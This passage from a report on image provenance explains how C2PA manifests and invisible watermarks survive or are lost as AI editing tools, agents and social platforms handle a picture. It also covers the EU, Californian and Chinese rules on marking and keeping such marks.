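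Several kinds of disagreement have an innocent explanation as well as a dishonest one:

| What a reader finds | How it can happen by accident | How it can happen on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest doesn't mention AI, but the watermark does | A tool dropped the manifest that disclosed it | The signer left it out |
| The manifest discloses AI, but no watermark appears | The AI tool added none, or a later edit weakened it | Someone removed it |
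| The attached and recovered manifests give different origins | The watermark came from a picture pasted into this one | Someone replaced the manifest or copied the watermark |

The joint check detects only the first of these. It would classify the second as "Authenticated Content", the same category as a camera photograph, because its rules don't use the source type when it finds no watermark.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats disagreement between a mark and a signed history as a reason to investigate. That is a better response than labeling the file "fake". An investigator could quickly resolve the inpainting example with the agent's log, but not from the file alone. Signing software could also avoid the problem by checking for a watermark before it signs. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA might require this check.

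### Forged and transplanted marks

The watermark itself may be the false evidence. Nemecek and colleagues cite studies in which attackers transplanted watermarks between pictures when the watermarking tools were open source. Someone could use a transplanted AI watermark to discredit a genuine photograph.

The hard binding offers some protection, because if the camera's manifest is still the active one and its hash matches, nobody can have added a watermark to the pixels since the camera signed them. An attacker would have to sign a new manifest for the altered version, and the photographer could respond by producing the original file.

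A transplanted recovery watermark creates a different problem, because it links a picture to the manifest of another one. C2PA suggests storing a perceptual hash in the manifest, so that a program can check whether the picture looks similar to the one the manifest was made for. This should expose a watermark copied from a picture of a harbour to a picture of a street. It might also reject the photographer's watercolour because its appearance has changed a great deal, even though its watermark is genuine.

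Attackers can forge hash matches too. Kazempourradi and colleagues altered unrelated pictures so that a search would return a chosen registered picture. With changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, they succeeded for 87% of pictures against the strongest hash in their benchmark and for 60% against SSCD. Against DINOv2-S, they succeeded for 36% with changes of up to 8 levels. Against PDQ, they succeeded in only 6% of cases even at 16 levels, which damaged the pictures considerably. The hashes that best survived ordinary changes were thus the easiest to forge, at least for an attacker who knew which method the service used.

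In another of C2PA's scenarios, an attacker makes the original watermark on a journalist's recording unreadable, adds a new one and registers a false history under it, without imitating anyone's mark. The lookup then works as designed and returns a well-formed manifest for the right file. The reader's only clue is that the signature belongs to the attacker, not the journalist.

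## What do today's editing tools and platforms keep?

The companies behind the main AI image tools now sign the pictures those tools produce, and several also add an invisible watermark. They publish much less about what their tools do to a picture's existing manifest. Adobe is an exception, at least for one of its products. Uploading the finished picture to a social network usually removes the manifest, although the network may read it first and add a label.

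Nearly everything known about editing tools comes from their makers' documentation, which describes how a product should behave. The evidence about social networks is better because outside researchers have uploaded marked files and checked the files the platforms returned.

### How Adobe carries a manifest through a crop

The AI Assistant in Adobe Journey Optimizer, a program for running marketing campaigns, can generate pictures and make simple changes to them. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* explains that cropping recreates the pixels, which would normally erase the manifest. The assistant therefore reads the manifest before cropping, then rebuilds it and attaches it to the result. It does the same when it adds text or combines pictures.

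| Action | When the result has a manifest | What the manifest records about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a picture | Always | The new use of a generative model |
| Crop | If the source had one | The source's AI history; the crop adds nothing to it |
| Add text over a picture | If the background picture had one | The background's AI history |
| Combine pictures | If any of them had one | Every source that a generative model helped to make |

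If someone places an AI-generated product on an AI-generated background, the combined picture therefore gets a single manifest listing both sources, but a collage of two ordinary brand photographs gets no manifest.

Adobe's word "rebuilds" doesn't make clear whether the generator's original manifest survives cropping. Adobe's software has to sign a new manifest for the cropped picture, and C2PA's normal procedure would keep the generator's manifest with it as an ingredient. But the software could instead copy the old details into a new manifest signed only by Adobe, and a reader would then have to trust Adobe's copy. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* suggests the first method, since it says that a source's earlier history stays attached when someone combines pictures, even if the history came from another company's tool. It also says that the details depend on the application.

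These rules are hard to apply to the photographer's street scene, because it has a manifest but no AI history. The rule for crops suggests that the assistant would preserve the camera's manifest. But Adobe explains that a cropped stock photo in its example gets no manifest because there was no AI action. A tool that strictly followed that reasoning would discard the camera's signature from any photograph that AI had not yet edited.

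Adobe also warns that a picture may lose its manifest when someone extracts it from a PDF or imports it as base64, which encodes a file's bytes as text so that programs can send it in a message. Base64 encoding is lossless, so the loss must happen when software unpacks or re-saves the picture. This exception may matter more to agents than to marketers, since programs often pass images to each other as base64.

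Adobe's *C2PA metadata*, written for the business-to-business edition of the same program, states that people who receive a picture by email or WhatsApp can download it with the manifest intact. This is Adobe's description of its own product, and no one seems to have tested it independently.

Adobe extended automatic signing across its main product lines in August 2026, and customers can't turn it off. It covers pictures that a generative model made or edited, including those from other companies' models that run inside Adobe's applications.

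### What other companies attach

#### OpenAI

OpenAI puts both a manifest and a SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT and from its API, which other software uses to call its models. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that each is meant to make up for the other's weaknesses.

This coverage excludes API images from gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, two models OpenAI plans to retire soon. An agent that still calls one of them could therefore get an unmarked image, even though OpenAI marks nearly everything else. OpenAI also tells customers who use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud to ask Microsoft which outputs carry a watermark.

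Since 2024, OpenAI has updated the provenance record when someone edits a picture it generated. In OpenAI's example, a user edited a generated picture of a caterpillar in ChatGPT to add a Santa hat, and the new manifest showed that someone had edited the picture and how.

On its help page, OpenAI advises developers to preserve existing C2PA metadata where their file format and workflow allow it, but doesn't state whether ChatGPT preserves another company's manifest when someone uploads a file that has one.

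#### Google

Google Cloud's guide to C2PA metadata states that Google signs every image created or modified with the supported models it lists, but it doesn't specify what happens to an earlier manifest when an image is edited. The guide also describes any later change by a tool without C2PA support as tampering that makes validation fail. "Tampering" is too strong a term for an ordinary edit such as a crop, and validation fails only if the tool copies the old manifest into the new file instead of dropping it.

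According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, an edit may be too small for the watermark to be detected, as with some edits in Google Photos. If a Google model retouches a corner of the street scene, the manifest may therefore be the only readable record of that edit.

#### Black Forest Labs, fal and Topaz

Black Forest Labs makes the FLUX models, including the Kontext editor, which badly damaged watermarks in Wu and colleagues' tests. According to its *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, the company signs every final image from its own API. The manifest records the model and the time but not the prompt. A recovery watermark is optional.

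Two details of this procedure are puzzling. First, the manifest records a "created" action, which C2PA reserves for completely new content, and the company mentions no other action for editing models such as Kontext. If it labels edits the same way, the photographer's street scene would come back with a history that begins at Black Forest Labs. Second, the company lists the watermark as the last step, after the hash and the signature. Adding it then would break the hard binding. The company itself names watermarking as a cause of hash mismatches, so the real service presumably adds the watermark earlier.

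The hosting company fal runs many developers' models and lets other software call them. According to fal's *Verify*, the company signs the media that its hosted applications generate and adds an invisible watermark. The exceptions are live or streamed output and some configurations that don't apply signing. Its public checker looks for fal's own signature and watermark. In *Verify*, fal doesn't explain what happens to a manifest the picture already had.

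Topaz Labs, whose software an agent might use to enlarge the street scene, added Content Credentials in August 2026. There appears to be no published test of whether its upscalers keep the input picture's manifest.

#### The same model with different marks

A model's name doesn't reliably show what provenance information its pictures carry, because that also depends on who runs the model. A FLUX picture from Black Forest Labs' own API should have that company's signature, and one from fal should have fal's. If an agent's operator runs a downloadable FLUX model on its own computers, the picture has no signature unless the operator gets a certificate and signs it, because Black Forest Labs doesn't let others use its certificates.

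People can also run models other than FLUX locally. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen-Image 2.1, a downloadable model from Alibaba that can edit a masked region and use up to ten reference pictures. Someone who runs it locally doesn't send the picture through any company's signing service.

AutoRetouch, a smaller tool, promises in *AI transparency* that it never removes an existing AI-source value or replaces it with a weaker one. This applies to the IPTC field in a file's ordinary metadata, which is unsigned and which anyone can change. Still, an agent's operator can learn from the promise what will happen to an incoming label, which the larger companies' documents mostly don't explain.

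### The visible mark becomes optional

Google also used to put a small visible mark on pictures from its Gemini app. On 14 August 2026 it announced a setting that turns the mark off for images, video and music. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* reports that the setting doesn't appear in countries where the law requires a visible mark. Google didn't list those countries at the time, but it had already said on its help page for Flow, a video tool, that videos made in India, South Korea and Vietnam carry a visible mark.

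In an announcement reproduced by Android Authority, Google promised that the invisible marks, SynthID and C2PA metadata, "will always stay embedded in the background". This promise can only cover the file Google delivers, not the file the next tool returns.

People who chain several edits had a practical reason to want the visible mark gone. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the star-shaped mark from one step carried over into the next, where Flow animated or distorted it as if it were an object in the scene. This is only one user's report, but the explanation is plausible because the mark is part of the pixels that the next model receives. With the mark turned off, an agent gets a cleaner input, but people who see the result need software to find out that Google's model made it.

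### Valid signatures that a checker may not trust

Any company can sign a manifest, but whether a checking program trusts the signature depends on who issued the certificate. C2PA therefore maintains a list of trusted issuers and a second list for time-stamping services. Its conformance programme covers both lists, and also assesses individual products against the specification and lists those that pass. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had qualified as a conforming generator.

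Many companies sign pictures but have no product on that list. In late 2026, these seemed to include Black Forest Labs, fal, Topaz, the makers of Grok, and Adobe (for Firefly and Photoshop). The main manufacturers of dedicated cameras also seemed to be missing, although Google's camera app for Pixel phones had passed.

Google says that Gemini supports Content Credentials that use version 2.2 or later and come from products on the conforming list, and that it may not treat others as valid or trusted. People who check a file from an unlisted product may therefore see a warning even if the manifest has a correct hash and a sound signature. Gemini also can't read a manifest that a company stores online instead of in the file.

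Suppose the photographer's camera is unlisted, OpenAI's model removes the passer-by, and a model on fal produces the watercolour. Even if every tool preserved the earlier manifests, a strict checker might trust only OpenAI's manifest, which is in the middle of the chain. The file's active manifest would be fal's, so the checker might report the picture as untrusted. A program with a longer list of accepted issuers could accept the same file.

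The warning is also hard to interpret because an honest company outside the list could trigger much the same warning as Nemecek and colleagues' misleading manifests did. The reader has to look at the issuer's name and decide whether to believe it.

Gemini's watermark results need similar care. OpenAI's images also carry SynthID, but Google says the check inside Gemini, unlike the separate SynthID Detector, currently recognises only content from Google's own tools. Google also tells users on the Gemini help page that a missing watermark means its AI did not create or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that many alterations can make a watermark undetectable.

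Conformance applies to individual products, so it doesn't oblige a company's other services to preserve manifests. OpenAI says conformance gives platforms a trusted way to read provenance information and pass it on, but each platform decides whether to do so.

### Libraries, delivery networks and tool connections

Between branded services, an agent's picture may pass through software that few people see. An image library may crop it, a resizer may make a smaller copy, and a content delivery network, which stores copies of a website's pictures near its visitors, may convert it to another format.

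*Implement Content Credentials (C2PA) Without Breaking Your Pipeline*, a developer guide, warns that resizers, thumbnail makers and delivery networks remove metadata by default and then report success. An agent that receives a success message has no reason to look for a missing manifest. The guide recommends checking manifests when files arrive and storing the result.

This is a practitioner's advice, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test of which image libraries, workflow programs or agent tool connections keep a manifest. Software of this kind doesn't have to lose it. Cloudinary, which processes images for websites, announced in *Combating Fake Visuals* that its platform can add signed C2PA metadata.

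An agent's operator could run a basic test of what provenance information each tool keeps by sending a signed picture through it, validating the file that comes out, and comparing that file's history with the original's. Black Forest Labs advises its customers to test every step that crops, compresses, converts or exports a picture.

### What platforms label after an upload

In an early test in October 2025, Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. None preserved the manifest, and only one told users that the video wasn't real. That same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms were failing to keep their promises to label AI content.

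Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a more detailed test on 21 September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a highly realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so there were 17 files. Before uploading the files, the researchers checked each one for marks by inspecting its metadata and by using Content Credentials Verify and OpenAI's and Google's checkers. They then posted the files from an empty account and recorded after 24 hours which ones the platforms had labelled automatically.

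The middle column of the table gives the published result. The last column counts only the 11 files whose manifests Verify could read.

| Platform | Labelled, all uploads | Labelled, uploads with a readable manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube (video only) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |

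The paper's abstract describes the 61% as the rate for content that carries standard provenance signals, but two of the 17 files, both from the company Luma, had only a visible watermark. Without those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. YouTube labelled Luma's video and Instagram labelled Luma's image, so these platforms must have used something other than standard metadata. YouTube has had its own detection system since May 2026. Creators can remove the labels it adds, but not labels that come from more reliable signals.

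Platforms sometimes failed to label files even when the manifest was readable. TikTok names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, yet it didn't label either of OpenAI's files, Runway's image or Adobe's image, though it did label Adobe's video. YouTube didn't label the videos from OpenAI and Grok, and X didn't label any files from Adobe or the video editor CapCut.

Trust lists don't explain this pattern. TikTok missed files from OpenAI, whose generator C2PA has certified, and labelled both files from Grok, which seems to be outside the programme. The platforms may have their own lists of signers, or they may look for particular fields that some companies fill in differently. Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right because they could observe only the labels.

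The rates are higher than in an earlier 2026 test by Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise. In that test, YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. Instagram's rise to 82% is large, but the two tests used different files and generators, so the rise doesn't measure how much the platform improved.

The September test was also easy for the platforms. The researchers posted every file unedited, straight from its generator, and used a single account. A picture edited by an agent may have lost its manifest several tools before it reaches a platform. The test left out photographs that AI had only partly changed, so it can't show whether a platform would label the street scene correctly after a model had removed one passer-by.

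#### Labels on ordinary posts

The same researchers collected 10,722 public posts in August 2026, using search words such as "war", "police" and "storm" and terms related to AI. Three of the researchers checked a random sample of 500 posts by eye for deepfakes. Following EU guidance, they defined deepfakes as realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that a viewer could mistake for something authentic.

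Of the 43 deepfakes found with the non-AI search words, 14 (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

This is about half the rate in the upload test, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't see what signals the files contained when people uploaded them. Some files may have come from tools that add no marks. Others may have lost their marks in an edit before the upload, by accident or on purpose, or carried marks that the platform missed. The sample is also small, and it probably lacks the most convincing fakes because the researchers labelled only what they could recognise.

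A label doesn't show that a platform found a manifest, either, because creators themselves added 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. Labels can also be hard to find. About 60% of those on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible on the post, and users had to open the description to see the rest.

### What is left in the downloaded file

Before deleting their test posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they could and repeated the four checks. They were able to download from Instagram's video section, TikTok, X (images only), and YouTube (through the uploader's own account).

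The platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still read. These were probably SynthID watermarks, since Verify should also have found any surviving manifest. The paper gives no counts for this part of the test, so it doesn't show how often a watermark survived on each platform.

A platform can therefore use a picture's manifest to label the post but leave the manifest out of every copy people download.

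TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own labels into the downloaded files, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so for some files. A TikTok credential records that the platform considered the content AI-generated, but it can't replace the generator's signed record of which model made the picture and when.

Someone who asks an agent to edit a picture from a social network will therefore often start with a file that has already lost the record of its history. If the picture came from TikTok with a label, a well-designed tool can at least keep TikTok's credential as an ingredient. If it came from X, the agent may have nothing to preserve except a watermark, which it could detect only by sending the picture to the right company's checker.

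## What does the law require when several tools handle one image?

The EU, California and China all require certain companies to mark the pictures their generative AI systems produce. Their requirements are far weaker for tools that receive a picture someone else has already marked. For editing tools, the clearest commitment to keep earlier marks is in a voluntary EU code, and that commitment covers metadata but not watermarks.

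### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text to mark the systems' outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. The provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

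The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define these four terms. A method is effective if it lets people tell the provider's AI content from other content, and reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions. A robust method still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems. A provider that marks its pictures but gives people no way to detect the marks doesn't comply.

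The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July 2026 the Commission approved their content but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. On its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the Commission now describes them as adopted.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union amended the Act to give providers four more months to mark the output of generative systems already on the market. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* ends this transition on 2 December 2026, so providers of older and newer systems now have the same duty. Providers don't have to mark pictures made before August, so an agent may still receive AI pictures that lawfully have no mark.

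A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Which edits need a mark?

The Act exempts AI systems from marking to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission lists minor cropping, format conversion, compression, noise reduction and sharpening as exempt. An edit is not exempt if it changes the content's meaning, style or intent. Removing, replacing or inserting people or objects requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning and substance.

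In the street scene, the crop doesn't need a mark because a plain code library isn't an AI system. The watercolour edit needs one because the model changes the style of the whole picture.

The inpainting is harder to classify. Removing a stranger from the edge of a street may not change the picture's meaning, and the guidelines list deleting a background as an exempt edit. But they also state that standard editing doesn't involve generating new content, and the inpainting service generates new pavement where the passer-by stood. If the passer-by were a politician in a news photograph, the service would need to mark the result on either reading of the guidelines. The service usually can't determine why a person matters in a picture, so marking every inpainted picture is the safer policy.

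The guidelines exempt sharpening and filling in pixels for clarity, which should cover an upscaler that cleans up enlarged edges. A generative upscaler can add new content, such as a face or the lettering on a shop sign, but the guidelines don't give this as an example.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* warns that an exception that seems to apply under the Act may turn out narrower in the guidelines. But the guidelines also exempt colourising black-and-white images, which a reader of the Act alone might have considered a substantial change. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out that Article 50 may cover even narrow, single-purpose tools.

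Because of the exceptions, if an AI sharpening tool in a chain of edits drops a marked picture's manifest and weakens its watermark, the tool's provider has no duty under Article 50(2) to add a new mark.

### Who is the provider when an agent does the editing?

Each company that offers its own generative editing service is the provider of that service. The European Commission also applies Article 50(2) to agents whose actions produce AI-generated or manipulated images for people to see. A company that sells an editing agent under its own name is therefore probably a provider too, even if other companies' models make every generative edit. It may rely on those companies' marks, but it must still show that the agent's output complies.

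This matters when a tool loses a mark by accident. If the agent crops the finished watercolour with a library that drops the manifest, the agent's operator delivers a picture with only a watermark. The style-transfer company marked its own output correctly, and the library's developers have no duty because they didn't supply an AI system. But the operator has to mark the picture again unless the watermark meets the Act's requirements by itself.

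Responsibility is less clear when a photo studio connects several services for its own use. The guidelines treat a customer that uses a ready-made system in its existing workflow as a user, but treat an organisation that develops a system in-house and uses it under its own name as a provider. A studio that writes its own planner to choose and check edits can reasonably be said to have built a new AI system. A studio whose fixed script sends every picture to the same services in the same order has probably only used existing systems.

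Article 50(2) covers complete AI systems, not models supplied on their own, though the Commission encourages model makers to add marking. If an operator downloads an open model and builds a public editing service around it, the operator must do the marking.

#### Pictures that only the next tool sees

The inpainting service might argue that its picture needs no mark because only the upscaler receives it. The guidelines exclude outputs that pass only between machines and that people never see. They also allow companies with closed workflows in film, animation, games and advertising to mark only the final output.

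This argument is strongest when one operator controls the whole chain and keeps the intermediate images private. An independent service can rarely rely on it, because it doesn't know whether its caller is an agent or whether somebody will save the intermediate image. Where the exclusion applies, the inpainting and upscaling steps can lawfully leave no mark. The finished image would then need a mark showing that AI was involved, but not a record of each AI edit. The Commission says explicitly that providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain.

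#### The photographer's duty

A photographer who uses the agent professionally is a deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes but don't have to add machine-readable marks. A watercolour is unlikely to pass for an authentic photograph, but the realistic version without the passer-by could, so the photographer might have to label that version if the edit gave a false impression of a real scene or event.

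### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the Act's general terms into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and companies choose whether to sign. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

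#### Two layers of marking

For pictures that people can share online, signatories must use at least two layers, including digitally signed and time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata must state that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and a C2PA manifest can provide it. Perceptual hashes and logs are optional and don't suffice alone. A company may use a different method, even a single one, if it can prove that the method performs at least as well.

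The code encourages signatories to record what an edit did, such as removing an object, but doesn't require it. It also recommends using a single metadata marker for several operations by one system. A signatory could therefore meet its marking commitments with a label showing only that AI manipulated the street scene.

#### Keeping earlier marks

Signatories to the code promise their best efforts to keep the metadata marks on images they receive. They must retain marks that follow a recognisable open standard, and not intentionally alter or remove them, where this is technically feasible. They may change or replace metadata in good faith when this is necessary to keep the information accurate after processing. With C2PA, replacement should seldom be necessary, because a new manifest can carry the old one forward.

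This commitment doesn't cover watermarks. Black Forest Labs has signed, but the commitment doesn't require it to retrain FLUX.1 Kontext to preserve other companies' watermarks during edits.

It is also unclear whether signatories must keep the photographer's camera manifest. In the code's glossary, the European Commission defines marking as adding a marker to AI-generated or manipulated content, which seems to exclude a camera's record of an ordinary photograph. But the commitment refers to metadata marks on "input data" without stating that the input must come from AI. Excluding camera records fits the glossary better, but it would let a signatory keep every AI label in the street scene's history and discard the camera's signature.

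Signatories must also use their terms of service or documentation to prohibit customers and others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. For open-source systems, they need only alert users that leaving these marks intact is good practice. Signatories may not market or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks, including watermarks. An ordinary editor that damages a watermark as a side effect doesn't have that purpose.

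#### Robustness tests

Before releasing a system, and regularly afterwards, signatories to the code must test whether detection still works after typical processing, such as compression, cropping, rotation, resizing, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They must also test against attempts to copy, remove or alter a mark.

The code sets no minimum detection rate and no number of edits that a mark must survive. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own tests and industry practice. Under the code, the layers count together, so a watermark may make up for fragile metadata.

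The list of typical processing doesn't include generative edits by honest users. For text, it includes paraphrasing, a similar change, but for pictures the closest entry is "regeneration", which is listed under malicious behaviour. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could argue that a company should test instruction edits because they are now a normal use of pictures. The company could reply that the code doesn't list them and that robustness is required only as far as technically feasible. A watermark could therefore pass every test listed in the code and still fail after the watercolour step.

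#### Detectors

Signatories must provide a free way to detect each mark they use. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if their detector is expensive to run, but they may not charge groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and fact-checkers. If the public may see a system's pictures, they must also have access to the detector. Where technically feasible, the detector must show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique.

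Someone looking at the street scene may not know which company's detector to use. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this with a standard method for sending queries to the right detector, a publicly readable "signpost" in the picture, a shared detector, or something comparable. This should help people find a surviving mark, but it can't restore one that an edit has erased.

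#### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on visible labels, according to the signatory list of the European Commission (2026). The total is 266 because some signed both. The signatories to the marking section include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, fal and Topaz aren't on the list.

Suppose OpenAI's model removes the passer-by, Topaz's software enlarges the picture, and a model hosted by fal turns it into a watercolour. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has signed the promise to keep incoming metadata. The other two may keep it voluntarily, as Adobe describes doing in its marketing software. All three must mark their own outputs where the Act applies.

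### California's rules

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942 (2024), applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly users or visitors and is publicly accessible in the state. A small inpainting company could therefore have to mark its output in the EU but not in California. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

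Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must state the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. The company's free detection tool must be able to read it. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Companies must also let users add a visible disclosure. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

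The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether edited photographs need the hidden disclosure. It requires that disclosure in AI-generated content "created by" the company's system, whereas the rule on visible disclosures covers content "created or altered" by it. A company could argue that removing one passer-by alters a photograph without creating a new one. But the required details include the time of "creation or alteration", and the clause on licences refers to disclosures in content that a system "creates or alters". These passages suggest that the legislature also had edits in mind.

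Companies that serve both California and the EU also need to be careful with the unique identifier. The European Commission says that information about a picture's creator shouldn't be processed for marking and detection. An identifier for the picture can satisfy both sets of rules, but linking it to a user's account could conflict with the EU's.

#### Licensees, hosting sites and platforms

If a covered company licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to maintain the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that the licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. An agent's operator that uses an editing model under such a contract therefore can't switch off the disclosure. But this clause doesn't require the operator to keep the disclosure in the file when it later crops the picture with another tool.

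From 1 January 2027, AB 853 bars sites that offer the code or weights of generative systems for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. This rule could be hard to apply to weights alone, because the software around a model often adds the manifest and watermark. A site could refuse any model package without marking software, or argue that the rule applies only to complete systems.

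The same date applies to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to check for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and let users see it. They also may not knowingly strip such data or digital signatures from the content they distribute, as far as technically feasible. The rule isn't limited to AI-generated content, so it protects a camera's manifest as well as an AI company's. In the EU, the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

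From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California will have to give users the option of including a hidden disclosure in their pictures. More photographs will then contain a disclosure before they are edited, and an editing tool could fail to preserve it.

### Must a later tool keep an earlier mark?

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, come closest to a general ban on removing marks. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that marks the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's identity and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. No person or organisation may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or provide tools or services for doing so. An agent that loses a label through an ordinary export isn't acting maliciously. The rules don't specify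 how a second AI service should treat the first one's label.

The table applies the EU and Californian rules to the running example. The last column leaves aside bans on deliberate tampering.

| Who handles the street scene | Must it mark the result in the EU? | Must it mark the result in California? | Must it keep an earlier mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop library | No | No | No |
| Inpainting service | Yes, if the removal goes beyond minor editing | Probably, if it passes the size threshold | Metadata only, if it signed the EU code |
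| Upscaler | Probably, if it invents new detail | Probably, if it is generative and passes the threshold | Metadata only, if it signed the EU code |
| Style-transfer service | Yes | Probably, if it passes the threshold | Metadata only, if it signed the EU code |
| Agent's operator | Yes, if it offers the agent as its own AI system | Only if it counts as the creator of a large enough system | Metadata only, if it signed the EU code |
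| Large social network | No, if it only distributes the picture | No, if it only distributes the picture | In California, standard provenance data from 2027 |

Neither the EU nor California requires an editing tool to preserve another company's watermark. The EU AI Act does require marks to be robust, but that duty falls on the provider that adds the mark, not on whoever edits the image next.

Copyright law also gives some protection to information identifying a work's author or owner, which a manifest may contain. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits intentionally removing this information without permission, but only if the person knows, or in civil cases has reason to know, that the removal will help or hide copyright infringement. That could apply to someone who strips a photographer's manifest to pass off the picture as their own. It wouldn't apply to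 the crop in the running example, because the photographer ordered the edit and nobody removed the manifest intentionally.

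## What would a provenance standard need from agents that use tools?

The law rarely requires one tool to preserve another's marks, so what survives depends largely on technical standards and companies' own practices. C2PA designed its format for chains of edits, and a manifest can already hold most of what an agent would need to record. The open questions are how an image and its provenance record should pass between tools, which company should sign for which decision, and how to tell when a record has gone missing.

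### What C2PA already provides

C2PA's July 2026 white paper describes an assertion, c2pa.ai-disclosure, that gives more detail about AI use than digitalSourceType. It can include the model's identity, the scientific field of the content and the level of human oversight, though only the model type is required. An action or ingredient in the manifest must refer to the assertion, so the inpainting, upscaling and watercolour steps in the street scene could each have their own disclosure.

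The humanOversightLevel field comes closest to describing an agent's work. The white paper's example value is "prompt_guided". That fits the removal of the passer-by, because the photographer asked for it. It fits the upscaling less well if the photographer only wanted a larger print and the agent chose a generative model over plain interpolation. The field gives a general level of human involvement but doesn't show who made each choice.

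The assertion doesn't suit the crop because it requires a model type, and no model altered the pixels. The agent's software could list the language model that planned the job, but readers would probably mistake it for an image model. C2PA lets signers add custom fields to an action, so an operator could create one for edits that an agent ordered. Other companies' software couldn't interpret that field until a standard defined it.

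The white paper has no example of an agent that plans a job and calls several companies' tools. The nearest case is software that calls an image generator, gets back a file without a manifest, and labels that file as AI-made.

An agent's operator could also use the rule that lets a claim generator summarise part of a picture's history. That would keep long jobs manageable but also let the operator leave out an embarrassing edit. A stricter rule could let operators summarise their own steps but require them to keep other companies' manifests whole, which would make files larger.

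### Passing the manifest between tools

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for them to exchange requests and results. Developers have begun to offer provenance tools through it. Glama's *MCP Content Credentials Server* describes a community project that lets an agent read a picture's credentials from the file or, if that fails, from a TrustMark watermark.

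Digimarc, a watermarking company, released a server in May 2026 that can add, check and log provenance information. According to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*, the server issues a provenance seal only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request meet set criteria. This is the company's description of its own product.

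Both servers are extra tools that an agent can call. They don't change what the crop library or the upscaler returns, and an agent that judges pictures only by how they look has no reason to call them. So the operator's software that passes files between the language model and the tools would need to run the check automatically after every edit.

To keep the manifest with the picture, the agent's software would have to send the tool the original file, not just its decoded pixels. The tool would return a file with an extended manifest, or put the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file, which C2PA allows for formats that can't hold one. The reply would also include a short status showing whether the tool had extended the manifest, copied it unchanged or dropped it.

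With such a status, the operator's software would immediately detect that the crop library had dropped the camera's manifest. It would still have the signed photograph, so it could sign a manifest for the crop that names the photograph as the parent before calling the inpainting service. Even without a status, the software could detect the loss by validating the returned file.

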